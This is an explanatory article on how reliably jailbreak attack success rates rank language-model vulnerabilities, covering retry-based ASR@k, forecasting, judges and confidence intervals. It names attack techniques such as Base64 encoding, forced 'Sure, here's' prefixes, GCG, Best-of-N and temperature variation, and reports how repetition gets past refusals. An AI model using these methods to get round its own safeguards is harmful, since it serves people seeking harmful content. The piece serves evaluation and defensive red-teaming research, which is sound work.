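# How reliable are attack success rates for ranking language model vulnerabilities and choosing defenses?

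## How an attack success rate is produced and why teams rank by it

Developers train large language models to refuse harmful requests, but people keep finding prompts, called jailbreaks, that get around this training. Companies and researchers also search for jailbreaks, a practice called red teaming. Red teaming used to produce mostly examples of successful prompts and the responses to them. Increasingly, it also produces an attack success rate (ASR), which is the fraction of tested harmful requests on which a judge decides that the attack succeeded.

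People use attack success rates to compare two models, one model before and after a fix, two attacks, or the categories of harm in which a single model might be weak. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that the rates often don't support the conclusions people draw from these comparisons.

### From a list of goals to a percentage

A test starts with a written list of goals, each of which is one harmful request, such as asking for help building a phishing website. For *HarmBench*, a benchmark of 510 harmful behaviors, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to condense the acceptable-use policies of four AI developers into one summary. They used the summary as a guide to write by hand behaviors that they thought would break a law or a widely held norm.

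An attack then turns each goal into a prompt. Simple attacks encode the request in Base64 (a way of writing data as plain letters and digits), put it in the past tense, or add a line telling the model to begin its answer with "Sure, here's". Others use a second language model to write prompt after prompt, which takes much more computation. Sending the goal unchanged also counts as an attack and serves as a baseline.

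The prompt goes to the target model, which returns a response. "Target model" here means the whole system under attack, including its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the settings that control how it picks each word, and any filters around it. An attempt is one prompt and its response.

Last comes the judge, which labels the response 1 if the attack worked and 0 if it did not. The judge can be a person, a rule that searches for phrases like "I cannot help", a trained classifier, or another language model with written instructions. Averaging the labels gives the rate. For goals $g_1, \dots, g_n$, an attack $A$, a target model $M$ and a judge $J$,

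$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J\big(M(A(g_i)),\, g_i\big).$$

If the judge marks 31 of 100 goals as successes, the ASR is 0.31.

The formula averages over goals, but Microsoft's documentation for its red-teaming tool defines the rate as successful attacks divided by total attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues think the name "attack success rate" is misleading because jailbreak studies usually report the share of goals achieved. The two measures are equal when each goal gets exactly one attempt, but they can differ when the attacker may retry.

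### Scanners, scorecards and the list of things to fix

Running this process by hand across dozens of attacks is laborious, and a vulnerability scanner is software that automates it. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) examines garak (associated with Nvidia), Giskard (from a company of the same name), PyRIT (Microsoft) and CyberSecEval (Meta). In all four, the test suite is a collection of pairs, each made of an attacker that supplies prompts and an evaluator, the paper's term for the judge. Some attackers read prompts from a fixed file, while others have a language model write them during the scan. Some evaluators match strings, and others use a language model. The user chooses a model to test, and the scanner runs the pairs against it and produces a report.

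Microsoft's AI Red Teaming Agent, built on PyRIT, reports ASRs in a scorecard. According to Microsoft's *Run AI Red Teaming Agent locally (preview)*, a default scan sends ten prompts in each of four risk categories (violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm), and users can raise that to 100 per category. The scorecard gives an ASR for each category, each level of attack complexity, and each combination of the two. Microsoft calls the ASR the key metric for a system's "risk posture" and says the scorecard can help teams decide whether a system is ready to deploy. The documentation also advises people to review results before acting on them, because the generative model that does the judging can produce false positives.

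Garak's *Reporting* page explains that the scanner compares each result with those of other recently tested models, measuring how many standard deviations it falls above or below their average. The scanner then grades both the raw and the relative result from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). Garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* page describes a further step, which takes the worse of the two grades for each test and combines the tests into a single score, counting the more important tier of tests double. The same page warns that the score is "no substitute for examining the run results" and that using it in their place is a security risk.

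Mazeika and colleagues describe red teaming as a way for companies to discover and fix vulnerabilities before deployment. Every fix takes work, whether it is more training, a new filter or a rewritten system prompt, so a team that cannot fix everything will want to start with the worst vulnerabilities. The attack success rates in a red-teaming report seem to show which ones those are, and the team works through them from the highest rate to the lowest.

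Suppose a team tests its model on 25 attack categories, with 100 goals in each and one attempt per goal, and can fix only the top five. The 2,500 attempts produce 25 success rates, each measured in steps of one percentage point. If the fifth category is at 34% and the sixth is at 33%, changing the label on one attempt could tie them.

The scale is realistic. Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) ran 25 of garak's attack categories with up to 100 prompts in each in *When Scanners Lie*. That is large even by the standards of published research, where an entire safety dataset usually has 100 to 500 harmful prompts, according to *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025). A team running the ten-prompt default will generally run into the same problems as this team, but sooner.

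### What the rate is an estimate of

Chouldechova and colleagues use a medical trial to explain the problem with comparing rates. Researchers randomly assign patients to a new treatment or standard care and follow them for three years. In the treatment group 65% survive, compared with 40% in the standard-care group. Two jailbreaks might likewise have success rates of 0.65 and 0.40 on the same model. In both cases the first rate is higher, which is indisputable as a description of those patients or those prompts.

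"The new treatment is better" is a bigger claim. It also requires an inference from the patients in the study to patients outside it, and a value judgment that three-year survival is the right outcome to look at, rather than, say, side effects or cost. The researchers care about the true survival rate in the wider population, which is the estimand, and the 65% is an estimate of it.

The two estimands also have to be the same kind of quantity. If researchers compared two-year survival under the new treatment with three-year survival under the old one, the comparison would be invalid however many patients they studied. Chouldechova and colleagues call this requirement conceptual coherence. They pair it with measurement validity, which means that each estimate measures its estimand. When both hold, comparing the rates makes sense.

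What, then, is the estimand of an ASR? Their answer is that a tester has to spell it out, in what they call a probabilistic threat model with three parts:

- a goal distribution $\mathcal{D}$, the population of harmful requests that the test should represent;
- a success criterion $s$, the verdict an ideal expert would give on whether a response is actually a violation;
- the conditions, which cover what the attacker knows, what resources and how many attempts the attacker has, and how the target system is set up.

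With the conditions fixed and one attempt per goal, the estimand is the probability that an attack on a randomly drawn goal truly succeeds:

$$\alpha = \Pr_{g \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\, s\big(M(A(g)),\, g\big) = 1 \,\big].$$

This looks almost the same as the formula for the ASR, except that a finite list of goals replaces the population $\mathcal{D}$ and a fallible judge $J$ replaces the ideal criterion $s$.

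A precise threat model can still be a bad one. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a tester who counts a response as unsafe whenever it contains the word "hibiscus". A string search could measure that almost perfectly, but the result would have nothing to do with safety. A better judge or a longer list of goals can bring the ASR closer to $\alpha$, but neither helps if $\alpha$ is the wrong quantity to estimate.

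Testers also choose which population of questions a result describes. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 report from the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, performance on the exact questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because the test questions are only a sample. In NIST's data, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The team with 25 categories presumably wants a generalized measure, because attackers will not limit themselves to its 100 goals.

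### Random error and bias

An ASR can miss its estimand in two ways. Write $\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}]$ for the average result over many imagined repeats of the whole test, each with freshly drawn goals and fresh responses. Then

$$\text{ASR} - \alpha = \underbrace{\big(\text{ASR} - \mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}]\big)}_{\text{random error}} + \underbrace{\big(\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] - \alpha\big)}_{\text{bias}}.$$

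Random error comes from chance in which goals are drawn, and more data shrinks it. If the goals are drawn independently, testing four times as many halves its typical size. Bias is the error that remains no matter how many goals the team tests.

Suppose a fifth of the goals in a category are not really harmful, the model answers all of them, and the judge counts every answer as a success. If the attack works on 10% of the harmful goals, the expected ASR is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28, against a true rate of 0.10. Testing ten thousand more goals written in the same way would make the estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 0.10.

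Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 160 supposedly harmful prompts from a large comparison of jailbreaks by Junjie Chu and colleagues, who had written ten for each of 16 categories of policy violation. Success rates reached 0.8 to 0.94 in some categories, including Adult Content, even with no attack applied. But the Adult Content prompts include a request for tips on using adult dating apps, which no reasonable reading of the providers' policies forbids a model to answer. Of the ten Political Activities prompts, Chouldechova and colleagues found one that would clearly violate OpenAI's policy if the model complied, seven borderline cases and two that were clearly fine. A team that ranked the 16 categories by success rate could have assigned engineers to prevent answers that the policies allow.

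Bias can change a ranking when it differs between categories. If every rate were ten points too high, the order would stay the same. But there is little reason to expect the same bias everywhere, largely because nobody has calibrated the difficulty of the goals across categories. One category may get what Chouldechova and colleagues compare to a novice test while another gets a graduate-level one. They consider the comparison fair if the goals in each category come from what users of a deployed system really ask, since a higher rate then means that the system misbehaves more often on that kind of harmful request in actual use. Scanner prompts rarely come from such requests. Microsoft lists it as a limitation of its own tool that the data is synthetic and does not represent real-world distributions. For the team with 25 categories, this problem can affect any part of the ranking, because every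 comparison in it is between categories.

### What could put the wrong five at the top

Some uses of a scan escape most of these problems. Among garak's outputs is a log of every attempt that the judge scored as a success. If a person opens that log, finds working malware in one of the responses and confirms that it works, then the model can produce working malware, and it makes no difference whether the category's rate was 2% or 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues call this red teaming as an "existence proof" and leave it outside their criticism. A team whose release rule is "no confirmed failure of this kind" needs one verified case and no rate. (It does not work in reverse, since 100 refusals do not prove that the 101st goal is safe.)

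A top-five list is a different sort of claim, because it depends on how 25 rates stand relative to one another. Beyer and colleagues follow the evaluation pipeline from the dataset through the attack to the judge and find sources of noise or bias at each stage. For the team's list, the places to worry about are these:

- The goals in one category may be milder or easier to fulfil than those in another, so that the order partly reflects who wrote which list.
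- One attempt per goal can hide a category in which the model refuses at first and gives way on the fifth try.
- With only 100 goals per category, chance alone can move a rate by several points and carry the category past its neighbors.
- The judge may mistake refusals for successes more often in some categories than in others.
- The same goals might have produced a different order under another system prompt, chat format or attack wording.
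- Picking the five highest of 25 noisy rates favors the categories that chance happened to push upward.
- A rerun, a second scanner or the next version of the model could reshuffle the order before the team has finished its fixes.
- Even a correct ranking by rate may not point to the five fixes that would prevent the most harm.

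## What the rate counts: one attempt, many attempts, or every attempt

Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so a model can refuse a request and then answer the same request a minute later. A tester who sends each request once will therefore tend to get a lower success rate than a tester who sends it fifty times and counts it as a success if any attempt works. Both may report the result as the attack success rate (ASR).

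Suppose a tester makes $k$ attempts on each goal. There are at least three rates to report:

- ASR@1, the share of goals on which a single attempt works;
- ASR@k, the share on which at least one of the $k$ attempts works;
- an all-repeats rate, the share on which every one of the $k$ attempts works.

Chouldechova and colleagues list several more ways to calculate the rate. Some studies try many wrappers (fixed texts placed around the request) and count a goal as a success if any wrapper works on it. Others calculate a separate rate for each wrapper over all the goals and report the highest. If one wrapper works on only five of ten goals and another works on only the other five, the first method gives 100% and the second gives 50%. Researchers have called both methods "Top-1". Chouldechova and colleagues also found that papers often define their ASR ambiguously and leave the calculation out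 of their released code.

### How retries add up

Let $p_i$ be the per-goal success probability, the chance that one attempt on goal $i$ works. One attempt fails with probability $1-p_i$. If the attempts are independent and $p_i$ stays the same, all $k$ of them fail with probability $(1-p_i)^k$. The goal counts as a success unless that happens, so

$$\text{ASR}_i@k = 1-(1-p_i)^k.$$

If a goal has $p_i = 0.01$, one attempt succeeds 1% of the time. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) uses 90 attempts as an example, and with that many the chance of at least one success is about 60%. With 392 attempts it is 98%, although each attempt still has only a 1% chance of success.

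Requiring every repeat to succeed has the opposite effect, because the probability of success is then $p_i^k$. A goal that is achieved in 90% of single attempts is achieved in all ten of ten attempts only 35% of the time.

The number 392 comes from a paper by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, which compared their own attack, generation exploitation, with an attack called GCG. Generation exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. GCG searches for a string of characters to add to the end of the request. On the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, the paper reported success rates of 0.89 for generation exploitation and 0.31 for GCG.

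Chouldechova and colleagues found from the experimental setup that the two rates measured different things. For generation exploitation, Huang's team sampled eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 responses per goal. A scoring model picked the most harmful-looking one, and the judge labeled it. For GCG, they ran 500 search steps and then sampled a single response to the final prompt. So the 0.89 for generation exploitation is roughly an ASR@392, while the 0.31 for GCG is an ASR@1. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would try 392 of the 500 strings GCG produced during its search and count a goal as a success if any of them worked. Without such a test, we can't tell from the two rates which attack is stronger.

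### Asking again as an attack

Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how much of the success came from retrying. They collected 49 responses to each of the same 100 harmful requests under every setting. On the 13-billion-parameter model, the average one-attempt rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, which make the model's word choice most random. But the any-of-49 rate rose with temperature.

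The any-of-49 rate, which counts a goal as a success if at least one of 49 attempts works, can climb while the one-attempt rate stays flat if the success probability is spread differently over the goals. Suppose that at a low temperature 20 of 100 goals always work and the other 80 never do. Both rates are then 20%. Now suppose that at a higher temperature the 20 easy goals work 80% of the time and the 80 hard ones work 5% of the time. The one-attempt rate is still 20%, since 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.2, but the any-of-49 rate is about 94%. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a pattern like this in their data. Raising the temperature lowered the success probability of many goals and lifted others from practically zero to slightly above it.

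The team with 25 attack categories has the same problem. Two of its categories could both show a 20% success rate in a one-attempt scan, and the scan would not reveal that one stays at 20% and the other rises to 94% when an attacker tries 49 times.

Retrying alone can raise ASR@k, so Chouldechova and colleagues argue that any new jailbreak should have to beat repetition of the unmodified request. Junjie Chu and colleagues had given each of 17 jailbreaks about 50 attempts per goal but sent each of the 160 unmodified requests only once. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, the unmodified requests had a success rate of 0.31. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent each one 50 times at temperature 2.0, the rate rose to 0.83. The best jailbreak in the original study had reached 0.88, and most of the others were below 0.6.

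The two studies used different judges, so 0.83 and 0.88 are not strictly comparable. The 0.83 may also be too high. Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test on the same model with 50 requests, 100 repeats and a temperature of 0.8, the default in a popular program for running models locally. With one attempt per request, all three of their judges gave a rate of 0%. After 100 repeats, a search for refusal phrases gave 100%, a trained classifier gave 80%, and a language model with a detailed scoring guide gave 50%. One of the authors read the responses informally and estimated a rate of about 42%. Some responses were incoherent text that contained words from the request, and each extra attempt gives a judge another chance to count such text as a success.

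The classifier behind the 80% came from Huang and colleagues' work, and Chouldechova and colleagues used a classifier from the same work to get their 0.83. Still, even 42% is far above 0%, and Nguyen and colleagues reached it without a jailbreak.

### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

Measuring ASR@1000 directly takes a thousand attempts per goal, so researchers have looked for ways to extrapolate from fewer. One shortcut, putting the average success rate into $1-(1-p)^k$, overestimates ASR@k whenever goals differ in difficulty, because attacks succeed early on the easy goals and further attempts on the hard ones mostly fail.

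Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) examined this in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, using data from Best-of-N jailbreaking on 159 HarmBench requests. This attack repeatedly sends a prompt with new random changes, such as scrambled letters and odd capitals. They tracked the negative logarithm of the success rate, which is close to the failure rate when the success rate is high. For each request, it shrank exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. Averaged over requests, it shrank much more slowly for most models, following a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in attempts divides it by the same factor. They proved that such a power law appears only if enough requests have success probabilities very close to zero. Llama 3 8B had no such group of requests, since the attack succeeded on every one within the budget, and its success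 rate rose faster than a power law.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a three-step forecasting method called SABER.

First, make $n$ attempts on every goal and count the successes. Second, fit a Beta distribution to the per-goal success probabilities. This is a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and a smaller $\alpha$ puts more of the goals close to zero. The fit uses the raw counts and allows for chance in them, so a goal with no successes in 100 attempts may still have a small positive probability. Third, average the chance that all $N$ attempts fail over the fitted curve $f(p)$:

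$$1-\text{ASR@}N = \int_0^1 (1-p)^N f(p)\,dp \;\approx\; \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}.$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers between the integers. The exponent sets the pace. When $\alpha$ is 0.16, ten times as many attempts leave 69% of the unbroken goals still unbroken, and when $\alpha$ is 0.37 they leave 43%. A larger $\alpha$ therefore means that risk grows faster with attempts. (One remark in the paper has this the wrong way round.) In practice Feng and colleagues mostly use a version that starts from the rate already measured at $n$ attempts:

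$$\text{ASR@}N \approx 1-(1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

Two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini show why the exponent matters for rankings. One is ADV-LLM, a model trained to write strings that break other models. The other is text augmentation, the random scrambling used in Best-of-N jailbreaking. The middle columns are calculated from the parameters that Feng and colleagues fitted, and the last column shows what they measured.

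| Attack | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | ASR@1 (fitted) | ASR@15 (fitted) | ASR@1000 (fitted) | ASR@1000 (measured) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM | 0.16 | 0.44 | 27% | 52% | 76% | 75% |
| Text augmentation | 0.37 | 2.14 | 15% | 56% | 90% | 93% |

In the measured data too, ADV-LLM had the higher success rate on one attempt, but text augmentation had passed it by the fifteenth. A team that used one-attempt rates to decide which of these attacks to defend against first would choose ADV-LLM, even though text augmentation is more effective for a persistent attacker.

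To check the forecasts, Feng and colleagues made 10,000 attempts on each of 159 goals for 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. They then predicted ASR@1000 from only 100 of the attempts per goal, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but the 12 errors in its results average 1.66.) Putting each goal's observed success fraction into $1-(1-p)^N$ gave an average error of 12.04 points, largely because it implies that a goal with no successes in the first 100 attempts will have none in any number of attempts.

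That is impressive accuracy for a tenfold extrapolation, but the largest miss was 6.05 points, and nine of the 12 forecasts were too low, which could lead a defender to underestimate the risk. The method also needs more data than most scans collect. For the team with 2,500 goals, 100 attempts on each would mean 250,000 attempts. Fewer may be enough, since in a simulation limited to 10,000 attempts, Feng and colleagues got the steadiest estimate of $\alpha$ from about ten attempts on each of 1,000 goals.

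### When the attempts or the goals don't fit the model

Feng and colleagues tested how well the Beta curve fit each of the 12 combinations and found nine passes, one marginal case and two failures. The marginal case produced the 6.05-point miss, but the two failures missed by only 0.5 and 2.3 points, so a poor fit doesn't reliably predict a poor forecast. Schaeffer and colleagues needed an extra parameter to cap the success probability, because on most of their distributions even the easiest goals succeeded on only about 1% or 10% of attempts.

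*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes the power law, arguing that success probabilities across goals follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. If so, the exponent grows with the number of attempts, and a forecast with a fixed exponent will tend to be too low at large budgets. That would fit the direction of SABER's errors, though nobody has shown that it is the cause. Most of Biroli's experiments used an attack that adds noise to the numbers representing the prompt inside small open models, which someone typing into a chatbot cannot do.

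A filter might block certain requests every time, but a Beta distribution gives every goal some chance of success, so the predicted ASR@N always approaches 100% as N grows. Feng and colleagues offer a variant in which a share $\pi$ of goals has zero success probability and the rate levels off at $1-\pi$. After 100 failures on a goal, a tester cannot tell whether its success probability is zero or one in a million, yet the forecast for a very large number of attempts depends on which the tester assumes.

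The attempts may not be independent either. Suppose that for one goal 1% of rewordings always work and the rest never do. Sending 100 different rewordings succeeds 63% of the time, while picking one rewording and sampling 100 responses to it succeeds 1% of the time, even though the average chance per attempt is 1% in both cases. Biroli therefore counts new rewordings and repeated responses separately. A report that gives only the total number of attempts doesn't show how many of each the attacker used.

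Some attacks, such as PAIR and TAP, use a second language model to revise the prompt based on the target's refusals. Later attempts are therefore better informed than the first, and a single fixed $p_i$ no longer describes the goal. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in language model evaluation, notes that near-duplicates, independent variants and adaptive attacks all produce different curves.

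The safest course is to measure how the success rate changes as an attack gets more attempts. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 attacks the same number of calls to the target model and recorded the success rate at each budget. Against Llama 3.1 8B, TAP led Best-of-N by 60.5% to 43.5% after five calls, but Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5% after 100. Nguyen and colleagues also saw two attacks swap places when they changed the budgets. Attacks with equal success rates can also require different amounts of effort. Rainbow Teaming matched Best-of-N's 96.0% with an average of 17.9 calls per goal, compared with 27.4 for Best-of-N. However, it needed a second language model, and *Fair ASR* counts that model's work separately because a limit on calls to the target doesn't restrict it.

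### Success on every repeat

ASR@k counts a jailbreak that works once in a hundred tries as a full success. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) argue that this overstates the success of unreliable attacks, and they count a jailbreak only if the judge returns a harmful verdict $k$ times in a row. They tested four attacks on five open models, using two versions of Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, as judges. Raising the requirement from one harmful verdict to ten in a row lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 configurations. PAIR, for example, fell from 96% to 80%.

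The drop of 12 to 24 points measures how often the judge changes its verdict on borderline responses, not how often a jailbreak fails when someone reuses it. When Monteuuis and colleagues set the judge's temperature to 0, which removed the randomness from its verdicts, the drop disappeared and the ten-verdict rate equaled the one-verdict rate. At a judge temperature of 1.0, the ten-verdict rate for Crescendo, an attack that works over several turns of conversation, was 32%, down from 86% at temperature 0. Testing whether a jailbreak is reusable would mean sending it to the target repeatedly and scoring each new response with a judge that gives consistent verdicts.

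The test set was probably small as well. Monteuuis and colleagues describe ten prompts in the main text but calculate confidence intervals from 1,000 in the appendix. Ten seems more plausible, since they say they used a subset of JailbreakBench, which has only 100 harmful requests. With ten prompts, one changed label moves a run's rate by ten points. The attacks ranked in the same order (PAIR, then TAP, then Best-of-N) with one verdict and with ten, but a result from ten prompts is weak evidence that rankings would generally stay the same after that change.

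Repeating an attempt is still useful when the target model's temperature is set to 0, because its responses can still vary. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two commercial models at that setting. The responses matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### Which count fits which attacker

For a casual user who asks once and gives up, the relevant rate is ASR@1, measured with the settings the product uses. The same rate also predicts the total number of harmful answers. If users send 10,000 harmful requests a day and the average success probability is 1%, the model will give about 100 harmful answers a day, however that probability is spread over the goals. This prediction only works if the test goals resemble what users ask.

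For a patient attacker who keeps trying to get one particular answer, ASR@k is the better measure, with $k$ set to the number of attempts the attacker can realistically make. He et al. point out that commercial providers limit how fast customers can send requests and may suspend accounts that keep probing. A success rate after 10,000 attempts is therefore of little use for judging the risk from an attacker who will lose the account after 50. The test should include attacks that adapt to refusals, because a patient attacker would adapt too.

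An attacker running an automated campaign can spread attempts over many accounts, or run an open model on their own hardware, where no provider is watching. For this attacker, ASR@1000 or higher is a reasonable measure, and so is the number of attempts needed to reach a given success rate. Feng and colleagues found that reaching 95% took 484, 320 and 223 attempts per goal for three combinations of attack, model and judge. Their forecasts from 200 attempts were 466, 382 and 197, close enough to distinguish a campaign of hundreds of attempts from one of thousands. An all-repeats rate is useful for an attacker who publishes or sells a jailbreak prompt and needs it to work for other people nearly every time.

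A team that isn't sure which attacker it faces can keep its options open by logging every attempt. If a goal succeeds on $c$ of $n$ independent attempts, then for any budget $k$ up to $n$ its chance of at least one success is estimated by

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}.$$

For instance, if one of ten attempts succeeds, the estimated chance of at least one success in five attempts is 50%. Making ten attempts per goal would raise the team's scan from 2,500 attempts to 25,000 and let the team rank the 25 categories at every attempt budget from one to ten. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends choosing the budgets before the test. Otherwise, the team might choose the budget that puts its preferred five categories at the top.

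## Sampling error: how far the rate moves by chance

Suppose one of the team's 25 categories produces 20 successes in 100 goals, with one attempt on each. If the team wrote another 100 goals of the same kind and repeated the test, it would probably get a somewhat different number, even with the same model and a perfect judge. The standard error measures the typical size of this movement. For an observed rate $\hat{p}$ on $n$ independently drawn goals, it is

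$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}.$$

For 20 successes in 100, that is $\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.8 / 100} = 0.04$, or four percentage points.

A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that should capture the true rate in 95% of repeated tests. The textbook version extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured rate, which gives 12.2% to 27.8%. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve.

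Two other intervals suit counts of successes better. The Wilson interval considers every possible true rate $p$ and keeps those within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, using the standard error that $p$ itself implies. Its two ends are

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96,$$

or 13.3% to 28.9% here. The Clopper-Pearson interval, also called the exact interval, skips the bell curve. It keeps a rate $p$ unless 20 or more successes, or 20 or fewer, would have a probability below 2.5% under that rate. It gives 12.7% to 29.2%. So a measured rate of 20% means a true rate somewhere between about 13% and 29%.

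Published results have the same uncertainty. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) tests attacks on models that accept images. It reports a 20% success rate for one attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 100 trials, with the same Wilson interval of 13.3% to 28.9%. In the team's scan, the interval is about 25% to 44% for the fifth category's 34% rate and about 25% to 43% for the sixth category's 33% rate.

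### When the textbook interval fails

The textbook interval works badly for small tests and for rates near 0% or 100%. If no attack succeeds, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval implies that the attack can never work. With 100 goals and one to three successes, the interval extends below zero.

| Result | Textbook | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | −4.8% to 44.8% | 5.7% to 51.0% | 2.5% to 55.6% |
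| 20 of 100 | 12.2% to 27.8% | 13.3% to 28.9% | 12.7% to 29.2% |
| 0 of 100 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% | 0% to 3.6% |

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the textbook formula for evaluations with many questions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) accepts it for thousands of questions but not for small tests. Bowyer and colleagues simulated 20,000 tests at each of four sizes, with true rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian interval stayed close to 95% even in much smaller tests. They consider the Clopper-Pearson interval safe but wider than necessary.

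For 20 successes in 100, the choice of formula moves the ends of the interval by only about one percentage point. It matters more for the categories at the very bottom of the list and for tests with ten prompts. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) also recommends the Wilson interval for a single success rate on 15 to 100 items. Arawjo's software reports no statistics below 15 items, so it would report none for a ten-prompt category from Microsoft's default scan.

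### Two layers of chance

Running more attempts on the same goals narrows the interval only up to a point. The rate depends on which goals the team happened to write and which responses the model happened to give, and more attempts reduce only the variation from the responses.

Let $p$ be the per-goal success probability, which varies from goal to goal. If the team draws $n$ goals, makes $m$ independent attempts on each and averages all the results, the variance (the square of the standard error) is

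$$\text{Var} = \underbrace{\frac{\text{Var}(p)}{n}}_{\text{draw of goals}} + \underbrace{\frac{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{nm}}_{\text{draw of responses}}.$$

More attempts shrink only the second term, while more goals shrink both.

For a worked case, take 100 goals whose success probabilities follow a Beta(0.4, 1.6) distribution, from the same family of curves that Feng and colleagues fitted to their data. The mean is 0.2, $\text{Var}(p)$ is 0.053 and $\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]$ is 0.107. The standard error then falls with the number of attempts as follows:

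| Attempts per goal | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 points |
| 2 | 3.3 points |
| 10 | 2.5 points |
| No limit | 2.3 points |

After ten attempts per goal, there is almost nothing left to gain. A team with 1,000 attempts to spend would do better to try 1,000 different goals once each, which would bring the standard error down to 1.3 points. (That is for estimating the one-attempt rate. Estimating ASR@k still takes repeated attempts.)

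A common mistake, after making ten attempts on each of 100 goals, is to put $n = 1{,}000$ into the simple formula. This also gives a standard error of 1.3 points, but the correct figure is 2.5. The resulting "95%" interval would contain the true rate only about two-thirds of the time. Miller warns against this pooling and recommends averaging the attempts on each question, then calculating the standard error from those averages. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluations, gives the same warning about repeated samples.

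Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) measured how much the result of a single attack varies when it is repeated, in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*. They had GPT-4o write 384 attacks, ran each one unchanged 50 times against a GPT-4o target at temperature 1, and used GPT-4o as the judge too. The success rates of individual attacks clustered near zero, with another group spread over higher values. A single run can therefore make a weak attack look successful or a strong one look ineffective.

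Freenor and colleagues report that the estimates for individual attacks barely changed beyond 50 repeats. But an attack that works half the time still has a standard error of seven percentage points after 50 repeats. That is precise enough to separate attacks that rarely work from attacks that usually do, but two attacks ten points apart could easily be ranked in the wrong order.

### Which layer to count

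Some evaluators count only the draw of responses. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) does this because every experiment uses the same tasks. In the worked case with ten attempts per goal, this would reduce the standard error from 2.5 points to 1.0. The smaller figure is legitimate for the narrower question of how the model performs on this exact list, which NIST calls benchmark accuracy. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, argues that most evaluations are meant to measure something beyond their own questions, so the draw of questions has to count. The same applies to the team with 25 categories.

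Rerunning the same list with a new random seed also shows only the variation in responses. Monteuuis and colleagues ran their attacks with five seeds and found that success rates varied by up to 20 percentage points in most configurations and by 50 in one. They attributed part of the 50-point spread to their set of ten prompts. With ten goals drawn from the Beta distribution above, chance in the responses alone would typically make five runs differ by about 24 points from lowest to highest, so it could explain most of the spreads they found.

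Miller advises against removing the second layer of randomness by setting the target's temperature to 0. Suppose success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and at temperature 0 every goal with a probability above 0.5 always works and every other goal always fails. The average stays at 50%, but $\text{Var}(p)$ triples from 1/12 to 1/4. All the variance now comes from the draw of goals, and repeated attempts can't reduce it. In Miller's second example, the average also changes, from 67% to 75%. Beyer and colleagues report that most jailbreak research tests models at temperature 0, although chatbots usually run with some randomness.

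### Near-duplicate goals

The formulas so far assume that the team draws each goal independently, which isn't true of many safety datasets. Beyer and colleagues point out that HarmfulQA, for example, contains 20 prompts of the form "How can I use cultural studies to [harmful end]?" A model that refuses one of these will probably refuse most of the others, so 20 such prompts provide less information than 20 unrelated ones.

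The usual correction is the design effect. If goals come in families of $c$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between results within a family, the effective number of goals is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (c-1)\rho}.$$

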